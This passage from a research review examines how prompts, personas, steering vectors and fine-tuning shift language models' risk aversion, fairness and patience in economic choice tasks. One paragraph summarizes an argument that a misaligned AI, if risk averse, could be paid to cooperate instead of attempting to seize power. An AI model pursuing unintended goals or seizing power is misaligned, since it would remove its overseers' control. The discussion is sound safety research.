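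For the cost prompts, re-estimating the costs from the prompted decisions raised the correlation between predicted and actual improvements from 0.56 to 0.91. Most of the prediction error therefore seems to come from models acting on different costs from the ones stated in the prompt. But a developer can learn those costs only by running the prompt, so 0.56 is the fairer measure of forecasting accuracy.

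The cost prompts also affected beliefs. When the researchers repeated the probability question, Llama 4 Scout's answers typically differed by 0.10. When they added the costs to the question, its answers typically moved by 0.22, although the cost of missing a disease has no bearing on whether the patient has it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was much steadier, with corresponding changes of 0.09 and 0.11. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes such side effects from miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction. It finds side effects even in strong models.

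Instructions without numbers leave more to the model's interpretation. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of 16 values in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, then repeated their dilemmas. If the models had merely overlooked their principles, this reminder should have brought their choices closer to the ranking. The match between choices and ranking improved modestly for a few small models, such as Gemma 3 (4B), but got worse for many others, including the Claude models. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues, cited by Mahajan and colleagues, found an improvement of about 23% with three values and 4% with six.

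One possible reason is that a ranking doesn't specify how much more one value matters than another. A model told that truthfulness outranks privacy still has to decide whether a small lie is worse than a large leak. Some of the rankings were also based on few decisive answers.

Words such as "cautious" also shift a model's risk tolerance without setting it to a chosen level. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models a 13-question risk questionnaire. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with neutral wording, 44.6 with an aggressive prompt and 15.9 with a cautious one, close to the minimum of 13. All six models moved in the expected directions, but the prompts offer no way to target a specific score, such as 19. The researchers call the adjustment qualitative rather than quantitative.

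### When the target comes from a questionnaire

A numerical description of a client can produce a much more graded response. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models what share of a client's financial assets should be in stocks. For 100 household profiles, they tried every answer from 0 to 10 to a question about willingness to take financial risk. The recommended share rose by 5 to 8 percentage points per step, almost linearly through the middle of the scale.

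The main test used 800 real American households that had answered a similar four-option question in 2007 and again in 2009. The researchers kept each household's age, income, wealth and education at their 2007 values and changed only the risk answer. Where the two answers differed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical question moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Someone who knows the client's answer can therefore forecast the advice fairly well.

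The answer itself is less dependable. In the survey that supplied the profiles, 41% of households gave a different answer two years later, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. Some of those people may have changed their minds after the 2008 financial crisis, but the correlation was only 0.57 in a separate study with six months between the questions and no crisis.

An adviser can allow for this error by combining the answer with what the client's other details predict:

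estimated attitude = predicted attitude + w × (answer − predicted attitude)

where w = (r − R²)/(1 − R²). Here r is the reliability of the answer, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other details explain. With r at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, w is 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should move the estimate by a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far.

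That comparison assumes that the advice the models gave when told that the answer was very reliable shows how they would respond to the client's true attitude. It also depends on the reliability, r. If r were 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question, the advice would have moved only 1.1 to 1.5 times as far as it should have.

The same problem would affect a bank that estimated a client's β from a few choices and put the result in a prompt. If the client's β is 0.004 and the estimate is 0.008, a model that follows the prompt perfectly will be too cautious. Better steering makes this worse, because more of the estimation error affects the portfolio.

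Telling the models about the error didn't solve the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that the answer was not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose differently a couple of years later. Most models then relied less on the answer, but they mainly shifted the weight to age and moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. For clients who said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share rose from 4% to 22%, which would badly serve a client who really wants no risk. For clients who gave the two boldest answers, the share fell by 6 to 8 points.

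The size of the effect also varied between models. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 91% of its sensitivity to the answer, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three others kept less than half.

Asking the client one clarifying question worked better in a scripted test with 200 households. When the client's latest answer was a mistake, the question let the client correct it, which cut the unwanted change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed that the change was deliberate, the advice still moved by the full amount. The scripted clients always replied clearly, but real clients may not.

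### Showing choices instead of describing them

A client could also show the model some past decisions instead of a description. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw the first set of choices and another saw the instructions, and both tried to predict the new choices.

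The agent given the person's past choices got 74% right, the one given written instructions got 71%, and one that knew nothing about the person got 65%, so both kinds of information helped only modestly. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from expected utility. Two choices from the easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%.

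Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard utility function with a single risk-aversion parameter to each person's 13 choices, and it predicted 75% of the new ones. This is good evidence that a preference parameter can summarize people's choices, at least within one narrow kind of task. It also suggests that an agent given the examples gets about as much information from them as fitting the utility function does.

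The written instructions seem to have done poorly mainly because of what people wrote. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent using them got 73% right. Claude's versions were more than six times as long and mentioned expected value far more often. People were also bad at judging which approach suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

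When the written instructions and the examples given to an agent pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The same instructions and examples would therefore steer the two models differently.

### Describing the same problem differently

A prompt can change a model's choices without mentioning preferences. Cook and colleagues show this with a dictator game in which the divider keeps the whole pot if the other player rejects the offer. Some prompts addressed the model as the divider ("you"), some asked it to play a divider called Player A, and some asked it to advise Player A.

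The table shows their regression's estimate of the share of the pot each model offered when the prompt didn't ask for reasons. The last two columns give their estimates of g and a, the weights on being ahead and behind, converted from logarithms. The human averages come from *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which combines 289 estimates from 40 articles.

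| Chooser | Adviser | "You" | Player A | g | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
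| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| People | – | – | – | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Mistral Small 3.1 shares generously when it plays as Player A, but when asked to advise Player A, it recommends giving almost nothing. OLMo 2 hardly reacts to the change of role. A forecaster could not have predicted from the prompt wording which model would react this way.

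Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are, but the data support only part of this conclusion. Below an even split, raising the offer by 1% of the pot changes the score by (2g − 1)/100. Above an even split, it lowers the score by (1 + 2a)/100. The softmax multiplies both by κ, so the offers determine only κ(2g − 1) and κ(1 + 2a), which isn't enough to estimate κ, g and a separately. For Mistral Small 3.1, the published estimates imply a κ of 3.4. A κ of 10 with a g of 0.85 and an a of 0.38 predicts exactly the same offers, but this value of a is below the human average.

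This is the identification problem from premise 2. Offers clustered around an even split still require a g above 0.5, whatever the value of κ, and 0.5 is well above the human average of 0.33. The larger estimates, with g above 1, oddly imply that a player who is ahead would rather burn a dollar than keep it. The models had no chance to do this, because the size of the pot is fixed in this game.

Cook and colleagues also hid the game inside other stories, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full market price. The trader's payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, with the discount in place of the offer, but both Llama 4 models now offered no discount. Offers generally fell as the stories became more anonymous and looked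 less like sharing.

Studies of people had found less generosity towards strangers, so the direction of the effect was predictable, though not its size. The researchers say they found working versions through considerable trial and error. It is also unclear whether the stories changed a preference, since the trader already owns the position and few people who care about inequality would feel obliged to give a bank a discount. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause, that the original wording evoked the academic literature on these games more than the disguised versions did.

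### Assigning a character

Cook and colleagues drew 60 personas from a set of fictional Americans published by Nvidia and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in how much of the pot Gemma 3 offered, but less than 6% for every other model. Playing an accountant changed Mistral Small 3.1's explanation more than its offer. It offered 45% of the pot and justified the amount in accounting terms.

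Even for Gemma 3, the result depended on details unrelated to character. Moving the same description between the system prompt and the user's message changed the model's average offer by 18.5% of the pot. Personas with a background in business, education or science and technology kept more of the money but still mostly gave something, whereas Gemma 3 without a persona gave nothing.

These personas describe jobs, schooling and hobbies, so their weak effects may only mean that such details have little to do with sharing. Personas that state an attitude have stronger effects. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 (70B) chose among nine places to look for food, where places with more food also carried a higher risk of attack. The personas described how the agent felt about risk and whether it meant to seek or avoid it. The fitted risk parameter,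 which is higher for bolder choices, was 0.33 for the averse persona, 0.70 for the neutral one, 1.40 for the risky one and 0.65 with no persona.

The order of the personas was easy to forecast, but their exact values weren't, because nothing in the description of a risk-taker implies 1.40 rather than 1.10. The researchers also chose these three personas from eight after measuring how far apart they were. When the outcome depended on the average of the choices made by two agents with these personas, each agent moved towards its partner, and the more cautious one moved further.

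*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case with GPT-4.1 in a gambling task. The rich persona had $10,000 and was told to preserve its wealth, while the poor one had $50 and was told to take calculated risks. The poor persona's sessions lasted 34 times as long. Emotions can also act as a kind of persona. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), fear made models more risk averse whether the researchers induced it with a prompt or by changing the models' activations.

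Personas that describe the tradeoff in more detail, such as those Abels and colleagues used in social dilemmas, can bring a model's choices closer to a target. Those personas matched extreme targets better than intermediate ones. A persona this detailed is mostly a statement of the tradeoff itself.

### Control vectors and the job search

Because masking took so much trial and error, Cook and colleagues also tried steering vectors, which they call control vectors. They built the vectors from versions of the currency-trading story and applied them to the ordinary dictator game at various strengths. Pushing towards rationality generally moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards an even split. Gemma 3 began to share only at extreme strengths.

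The vectors came from one description of the game and worked on another, so they captured more than the wording of the trading prompts. The experiment shows control over the direction of the change, but the researchers didn't choose a target value of g beforehand or estimate which strength would reach it. A developer who wanted a g of 0.4 would still have to search for the right setting.

The job-search task was harder to describe with a utility function. For each set of wages, unemployment benefits and risk of death, Cook and colleagues looked for a wage above which the model usually accepted an offer and below which it usually refused. They calculated the discount factor, δ, that would make this threshold optimal. Gemma 3 almost always had a clear threshold, but Mistral v0.3 accepted nearly every offer, so its choices gave almost no usable estimates. Even some models with clear thresholds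 accepted wages below their unemployment benefit, which is not optimal for any value of δ.

Where δ could explain the choices, its average was generally between 0.2 and 0.8. The offers arrive daily, so a δ of 0.8 makes a dollar next week worth about 21 cents today. A person with a discount rate of 50% a year would have a daily δ of about 0.999. The basic prompt also included an instruction to maximize lifetime income, which would make δ equal to 1 apart from the risk of death. The low estimates may therefore reflect the model's failure to solve a difficult problem more than impatience.

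The estimates also changed with the problem's wording and payoffs. Compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the job-search wording raised δ by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. For Gemma 3, δ was about 0.26 lower when the unemployment benefit exceeded the average wage, although a structural parameter should not depend on the size of the benefit. Personas had almost no effect, even on Gemma 3.

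Control vectors were less reliable here than in the dictator game. They could move Phi 4's estimated δ across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. Vectors built for patience and vectors built for risk tolerance worked about equally well. So even when Phi 4's δ moved as intended, it was unclear from the choices whether the model had become more patient or more willing to gamble on a better offer.

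## Training a chosen level of risk aversion into a model

Instructions and personas usually move β in a predictable direction, but seldom to a chosen value. Buchanan and Foster tried to set the value by fine-tuning, which makes their experiment the most direct test of premise 4, that an intervention can move a parameter to a target value. They started with Llama 3.1 (8B), whose β they had estimated at 0.0091. They trained one copy towards a β of 0.0001, which is close to risk neutral, and another towards 0.0045. Both targets are below the original β, so the experiment doesn't show whether training can also raise it.

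### From a target value to a training signal

Ordinary fine-tuning would show the model a menu and the letter it should have picked. That teaches the model which option to favor but not how strongly. Buchanan and Foster instead calculated the exact logit gap the model should have on each menu:

target gap = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)

Here β* is the target value of β, and the differences are option A's figures minus option B's.

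On the menu with returns of 8% and 10%, the safer portfolio returns 2 points less than the riskier one, and its R is 1,036 lower. If the safer portfolio is option A, β* is 0.0001 and κ is 1, the target gap is −2 + 0.1 = −1.9. A model that matched this target would choose the riskier portfolio 87% of the time. Before training, Llama's gap on this menu was about 0.3 in favor of the safer portfolio, ignoring position effects. The error is therefore 2.2 logits, and training adjusts the weights to shrink it. With β* at 0.0045 and the same κ, the target gap would be about +2.7, which favors the safer portfolio.

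The penalty grows with the square of the error up to one logit and linearly after that, so that a few large errors don't dominate the total. Every menu also appears with the portfolios swapped and the sign of the target gap reversed, so a model that always leaned towards A would do badly on half of the training data.

The training data included 2,048 menus drawn from a grid of portfolios, 2,048 in which one portfolio dominated the other, and at least 2,048 in which the target formula scored the two portfolios equally. Training took less than an hour for the 0.0045 model and about two and a half hours for the 0.0001 model.

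### Penalties for hitting the target in the wrong way

The gap depends only on the difference between the logits for A and B, so a model could match every target gap while putting most of its probability on some other word. Buchanan and Foster therefore penalized any probability on tokens that named neither option. The untrained Llama had put about 10% of its probability on such tokens.

They dealt with position bias in two ways. When both letters described the same portfolio, they penalized the model for any gap. When a menu appeared in both orders, they penalized the model unless the two gaps were equal and opposite.

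To make the model ignore irrelevant options, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others and showed the three in all six possible orders. They penalized the model if the extra portfolio changed its odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. They also added smaller penalties for circular preferences and for the gap changing at the wrong rate when the return or the standard deviation changed slightly.

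An earlier version of the training lacked most of these penalties and built the base model's average position bias into the target gaps instead of trying to remove it. The table compares the two versions on the consistency checks used for the untrained models, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Added penalties | Same portfolio twice | Dominated option added | Transitivity | Estimated β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
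| Untrained Llama | – | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.0091 |
| Target 0.0045 | No | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.0045 |
| Target 0.0045 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.0046 |
| Target 0.0001 | No | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| Target 0.0001 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The estimated β was close to its target with or without the added penalties, and in the 0.0045 model it was slightly closer without them. The penalties were needed because a model can have the right β and still be easy to manipulate. Without the penalties, adding a worthless third portfolio to the menu could shift the 0.0001 model's log odds by about 1.5, enough to turn an even split into 82–18.

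The penalties also had a cost. In the 0.0045 model, 5 of the 120 sequences that tested transitivity became circular.

The comparison is cleaner for the 0.0045 model than for the 0.0001 model, because Buchanan and Foster also trained the 0.0001 model on more menus, went through them five times instead of twice and chose a different κ. Any of these changes could account for part of its improvement.

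Adding a dominated portfolio shifts the comparison by about 4.2 points of utility in the untrained Llama, 0.6 in the 0.0045 model and 0.1 in the 0.0001 model. The raw scores, where lower means more sensitive to the dominated option, make the 0.0045 model look more sensitive than the untrained Llama (0.80 against 0.92) because they don't account for the untrained model's very low κ.

### Why κ mattered

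Since β is a ratio of two slopes, κ cancels out, so in principle any value of κ would work for training. Buchanan and Foster initially set κ to the standard deviation of the base model's logit gaps. They report that this worked for the 0.0045 target but not for the 0.0001 target, and they attribute the failure to rounding.

The model computes in a 16-bit number format, in which a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. With a β of 0.0001 and a κ of 1, the whole difference in risk on the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios amounts to only 0.1 logits, less than one step. A smaller κ shrinks this difference further, so position bias can outweigh it.

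They solved this by fixing κ at a larger value. But rounding may be only part of the explanation. The 0.0001 model trained the old way had a κ of 0.73, so raising κ to 1 strengthened the signal by only about a third.

Raising κ further made the model worse at ignoring a dominated option. When Buchanan and Foster trained versions of the 0.0001 model with κ at 1, 2 and 4, the score for ignoring such an option fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. Part of the fall occurred because the score measures changes in log odds, which a higher κ magnifies, but magnification alone would have lowered the score at a κ of 4 only to about 0.80. In points of utility, the distortion nearly tripled, from 0.10 to 0.28. They chose a κ of 1 largely because of these scores, so the reported 0.95 is the best of three results and may be slightly too high.

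Training raised κ from 0.039 to 1.00 in the 0.0001 model and 0.72 in the 0.0045 model. On the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios, the untrained Llama picks the riskier portfolio about 43% of the time, and the 0.0045 model about 12%. Training halved this model's measured risk aversion, but it picks the safer portfolio far more often because, with a higher κ, its choices follow its measured preference much more consistently. A bank therefore can't rely on a lower β alone to get riskier choices.

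### How close the trained models came

Buchanan and Foster re-estimated both parameters on menus that they had not used for training. The 0.0001 model had a β of 0.000087, with a standard error of 0.000003. The 0.0045 model had a β of 0.00456, with a standard error of 0.000017. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their own figures contradict this. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

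- For the 0.0001 model, 0.000087 ± 1.96 × 0.000003 gives a range from 0.000081 to 0.000093.
- For the 0.0045 model, 0.00456 ± 1.96 × 0.000017 gives a range from 0.004527 to 0.004593.

Neither range contains its target. The targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors away from the estimates, too far for rounding in the published figures to explain.

The misses are still small. The standard errors here mostly reflect how far individual menus deviate from the formula, rather than the usual sampling variation, because a model's logits on a given menu don't vary by chance. The formula explains more than 99% of the variation in both trained models' logit gaps, so the intervals are extremely narrow and exclude the target even when the estimate misses it by a trivial amount.

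The 0.0001 model's β is 13% below its target and the 0.0045 model's is 1.3% above, but these percentages are a poor guide to the effect on choices. On the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios, the 0.0001 model picks the riskier one 87.1% of the time, compared with 87.0% if its β were exactly on target. The 0.0045 model picks it 12.4% of the time, compared with 12.9% if its β were on target.

The largest difference in R between any two test portfolios is about 3,200. Even for that pair, the miss could change a choice probability by at most about 1 percentage point in the 0.0001 model and 3.5 points in the 0.0045 model. So the 0.0045 model's 1.3% miss matters more than the 0.0001 model's 13% miss, which looks large only because its target is so close to zero.

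Buchanan and Foster missed both targets by the standard they named, but they came close enough to meet any standard a bank is likely to care about. Two targets are too few to establish a graded response. Nothing in the method suggests that a target of 0.002 would fail, but they didn't report trying one.

### A preference or a fitted curve?

The training pushes the logit gap towards κΔμ − κβ*ΔR. The estimation then regresses the logit gap on Δμ and ΔR and calculates β from the two slopes. Both steps use the same formula, prompt wording and type of menu. A model could therefore pass the test by learning only to compute a function of four numbers whenever it sees that prompt. A small neural network with four inputs and no language could pass too, and few people would call that network risk-averse.

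The new menus are a weak test of generalization because they fall inside the range of the training data. The training portfolios had returns of up to 26% and standard deviations of up to 80%, well above the highest values among the test portfolios. The test shows that the model didn't memorize individual menus, but it only required the model to interpolate between menus it had seen.

The high scores on the consistency checks have the same weakness, because training explicitly rewarded the models for passing those checks. When a model without that training has transitive preferences, that is some evidence that it ranks portfolios in a stable way, because nobody designed it to pass.

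None of this is a problem if the aim is to test the estimation method. Economists often simulate choices with known parameters to see whether their estimator recovers them, and Buchanan and Foster present the experiment partly as a validation of this kind. The experiment supports premise 2 because it shows that these menus can distinguish a β of 0.0001 from one of 0.0045 when the formula is right. The problem is with their broader claim that a principal (the person or company the model acts for) can install a preferred risk attitude that governs how the model resolves tradeoffs.

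The untrained Llama's β changed considerably between versions of the question, so the trained values may also depend on wording. Buchanan and Foster's tables of wording checks list only the seven base models, so they don't show whether either trained β would hold under the same change.

### When a fitted curve is enough

A defender of the experiment can reply that some users don't need anything more. Suppose a bank always sends the model the same form, with an expected return and a standard deviation for each of two funds, and an auditor wants to know whether the model will choose as the bank intended on forms it hasn't seen. The auditor can find out by estimating β on held-out menus, and doesn't need to know whether the model has a preference or has learned a curve. Someone who, like Gul and Pesendorfer, treats a utility function as a summary of choices would add that there is no further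 fact to look for.

This reply is sound, but it justifies using the method in few cases. If every decision is presented as four numbers on a fixed form, a spreadsheet can apply μ − βR exactly, with very little computation and no position bias. A language model is useful because it can also handle a client's letter, an incomplete prospectus or a question that nobody anticipated. In those cases, it matters whether the training changed more than the model's response to one form.

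Generalization matters even more for people who want to use risk aversion as a safeguard. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that if an AI system had goals its developers didn't intend, but was also risk averse, people could pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a safe payment to an attempt to seize power that might gain it far more but could easily fail. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can feasibly train such a system only on low-stakes gambles, while the safeguard has to work when the stakes are astronomically high, so a curve that holds only within the range of the training menus would be useless for this purpose.

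### Tests that would separate the two readings

The easiest test would be to give the trained models the compact and neutral wordings. The estimates should stay near their targets if training changed a general preference, but return towards the untrained model's values for each wording if it only taught the model how to answer one paragraph. In the compact wording, the 0.0045 model would be the most informative, because the untrained Llama already had a β of 0.00015 there. The 0.0001 model could therefore appear to keep its trained preference even if training had no effect on that wording.

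Another test would keep the same gambles but describe them without the words "expected return" and "standard deviation". A fund with an even chance of losing 7% or gaining 23% has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%. One with an even chance of losing 25% or gaining 45% has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 35%. These are the two portfolios on the familiar menu, so the utility formula gives them the same scores as before. If the 0.0045 model has the preference the formula describes, it should pick the riskier fund about 12% of the time here too. If it has only learned to penalize a large number after "standard deviation", it will have no such number to penalize. An arithmetic mistake could also make the model fail, so the researcher should separately ask it for each fund's average return and spread.

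Researchers have applied tests of this sort to other training methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained models on lotteries with two options and then tested them on lotteries with four. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) worried that models trained on menus of gambles might be matching the format of the questions, so they varied the format. They replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", placed the decision within a longer task, had the model act through a software tool, or removed the menu and let the model divide a budget as it liked.

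Without a menu, the models trained on menus often still answered in the format of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble, even though their training was meant to make them risk averse. Those models learned from worked answers or from pairs of better and worse answers instead of target logit gaps, so the result doesn't apply directly to Buchanan and Foster's models. But it does show that the problem described in the objection occurs in practice.

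Dhoot and colleagues also tested gambles close to the point of indifference, which can show whether a model has learned the intended degree of risk aversion or only to be cautious in general. A chooser with their target level of risk aversion values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should gamble when the alternative is a sure $37 and decline when it is a sure $39. Buchanan and Foster's models have already trained on thousands of near-ties in the original wording, so this test would be informative for them only if the gambles were worded differently.

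It would also help to train another copy of Llama as a control, using the same loss and number of menus but a rule that makes no economic sense, such as a penalty for odd-numbered returns. If the estimates recovered that rule just as precisely, their precision would not show whether training had installed a preference. Researchers would then have to compare how far each rule generalized beyond the menus, and risk aversion should generalize further than a dislike of odd numbers.

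## Whether trained preferences carry over, and what else the training changes

Premise 5 of the argument for control requires a trained preference to govern choices outside its training setting. Buchanan and Foster tested their fine-tuned models only on more portfolio menus. Other researchers have trained models on one kind of decision and tested them on others, though mostly for preferences other than risk aversion.

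### A selfish player and a Kantian one

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each player gets R points if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S.

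The first copy was meant to be purely self-interested, so its utility is its expected payoff against the opponent it expects to face. The second was meant to follow a partly Kantian utility that economists call *homo moralis*. It gives some weight, z, to the payoff a player would get if the opponent used the same strategy:

U = (1 − z) × (payoff against the expected opponent) + z × (payoff if the opponent used the same strategy)

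Lu and colleagues set z at 0.5. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so a strategy covers both roles. They based the expected opponent on people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after the other player cooperated and 11% after the other player defected.

One training example has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. A first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting, so even a selfish player cooperates when moving first. When moving second, the selfish player responds to cooperation by defecting, which earns 90 points instead of 81. This strategy averages 51.2 points over the two roles, compared with 49.7 for cooperating first and also repaying cooperation. If both players used the selfish strategy, they would average (90 + 34)/2 = 62 points, and if both used the cooperative one, they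 would get 81. The Kantian score is the average of the two figures for each strategy, which is 56.6 for the selfish one and 65.3 for the cooperative one, so the Kantian player repays cooperation.

Each copy trained on 400 such games, each with its own payoffs and a worked calculation of the best strategy. In 320 of them, the best strategy differed from what an altruistic or inequality-averse player would choose. The researchers then tested both copies on six prisoner's dilemmas and on two games that the training didn't include. In the trust game, the first player can invest money with the second, who either returns a share or keeps everything. In this version of the ultimatum game, refusing a lopsided split leaves both players with 10 points.

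| Choice | Untrained GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Repays cooperation with cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts a lopsided split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

When the first mover cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, the copy trained to be self-interested never cooperated in return. Untrained GPT-4o nearly always did, even when prompted to be purely self-interested.

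The Kantian copy also responded to the payoffs. In one of the games, T is 90, R is 45 and S is 10, so two players who both betrayed cooperation would average 50 points, compared with 45 from cooperating. The copy repaid cooperation only 32% of the time in that game and every time in the other five. The formula also narrowly favors betrayal in the next-closest of those five, by 41.4 to 41.0, so the copy switched to betrayal slightly later than the formula predicts.

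The self-interested copy's first moves look more like a habit. Given the beliefs it reported about its opponent, defecting first would have given it a higher payoff in all six games, but it always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suspect this comes from the training data, which included many games where cooperating first was the best move.

The results in the other two games are worse. A selfish player in the trust game should always keep the money, but the self-interested copy returned it 55% of the time. It did so more often when keeping the money paid 90 points (77%) than when it paid 80 (33%), the opposite of what self-interest implies. In a variant without cues about the agent's identity, it returned the money only 9% of the time.

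Under both formulas, the model should accept any of the lopsided splits offered in the ultimatum game, because refusing always earns fewer points. Training made both copies refuse more often. The self-interested copy always refused an offer worth 15 points and took 10 instead, so training for self-interest made the model less self-interested on this choice.

Lu and colleagues also fitted one utility function to all three games, with a Kantian weight z, a weight a on being behind, and a weight g on being ahead. For the self-interested copy, all three weights should be zero. Its g fell from GPT-4o's 0.61 to 0.22, but its z rose from 0.05 to 0.17. The Kantian copy's z reached 0.41, fairly close to the target of 0.5, but its g was still 0.44 instead of zero. The choice scale κ also fell from 0.57 to 0.22 in the self-interested copy and to 0.41 in the Kantian one, so payoffs explained their choices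 less well. The researchers treat these estimates as a summary of behavior and don't claim to have recovered the models' true preferences.

### Cars and prices

The next test was further from the training data. Each model received a scenario in which it was riding in a self-driving car that must either hit 20 pedestrians or sacrifice its passengers. It then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it would be to buy a car that saves the most lives. The self-interested copy averaged 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The Kantian copy averaged 67 for a coworker and 66 for a family member, and GPT-4o without the extra training averaged 71 and 66.

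Lu and colleagues attribute the self-interested copy's drop to self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the copy's utility function has no term for family, and the model is a passenger in both versions. A purely selfish buyer would want a car that protects its passengers in either case, yet this copy rated that car 0 on average with family and about 1 with a coworker. The Kantian copy's steady answers are also weak evidence, because they are so close to the untrained model's.

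In the pricing test, two copies of the same model sold similar products for 300 rounds, and each unit cost 1 to make. Two selfish sellers in a one-off game would each charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival raises sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

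| Prompt stresses | Untrained GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

With the second prompt, the self-interested copy's average price is almost exactly the selfish equilibrium. Lu and colleagues consider the Kantian copy's low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula implies that such preferences should raise prices. It includes only the seller's own profit, and a seller who considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more. With z at 0.5, the one-off equilibrium is about 1.71. Repeated play can support other prices, but it doesn't obviously explain why Kantian sellers would charge less than selfish ones.

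The training therefore changed pricing, but the trained utility function did not carry over. The Kantian copy may have learned a looser association between morality and fair prices. Changing the prompt moved prices by 0.20 to 0.31, compared with 0.05 to 0.20 for training.

### An AI manager

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, had Llama 3.1 (8B) play a manager who sets wages, prices or spending on social benefits. Each option lists the resulting welfare W of shareholders, employees, customers and society, and the researchers describe the manager's choices with

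U = (Σ θ_i W_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the weights θ add up to 1, and a lower ρ means more aversion to leaving one group far behind the others.

In one problem, raising the wage from $7.07 to $11.32 moves about $20.60 from shareholders to employees without affecting the other groups. A manager who cares only about shareholders picks $7.07, and one who gives them no weight picks $11.32. With equal weights and a ρ of 0.75, the best of the four options is $8.19, which divides the money most evenly.

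Without further instructions, the model favored shareholders and employees over customers and society. Prompts that described the firm as for-profit, welfare-maximizing or nonprofit moved its choices only partway toward the intended goals. Foster and Rawski then fine-tuned one copy of the model for each type of firm on 10,000 problems, using the highest-utility option and a random alternative for each problem. On 1,000 held-out problems, the copies' choices were more consistent and closer to their firms' goals.

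The held-out test problems have new numbers but involve the same wage, price and social-spending decisions as the training problems. The training pairs show only which option is better, not by how much, so they set no target for κ.

Foster and Rawski also gave the copies a personality questionnaire with 100 statements. The for-profit copy's answers differed significantly from the untrained model's on 73 statements, the welfare-maximizing copy's on 24 and the nonprofit copy's on 76. The nonprofit copy's agreement that it wouldn't use flattery to get a raise fell from 4.8 to 2.0 out of 5, and its agreement that it would like to live in an expensive neighborhood rose from 1.1 to 3.7. Its utility function ignores shareholders, but that doesn't imply that it should become more materialistic. Kocielnik and colleagues showed with steering vectors, though, that a model's self-description can change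 without its choices changing, so these answers don't establish that the nonprofit copy would act greedily.

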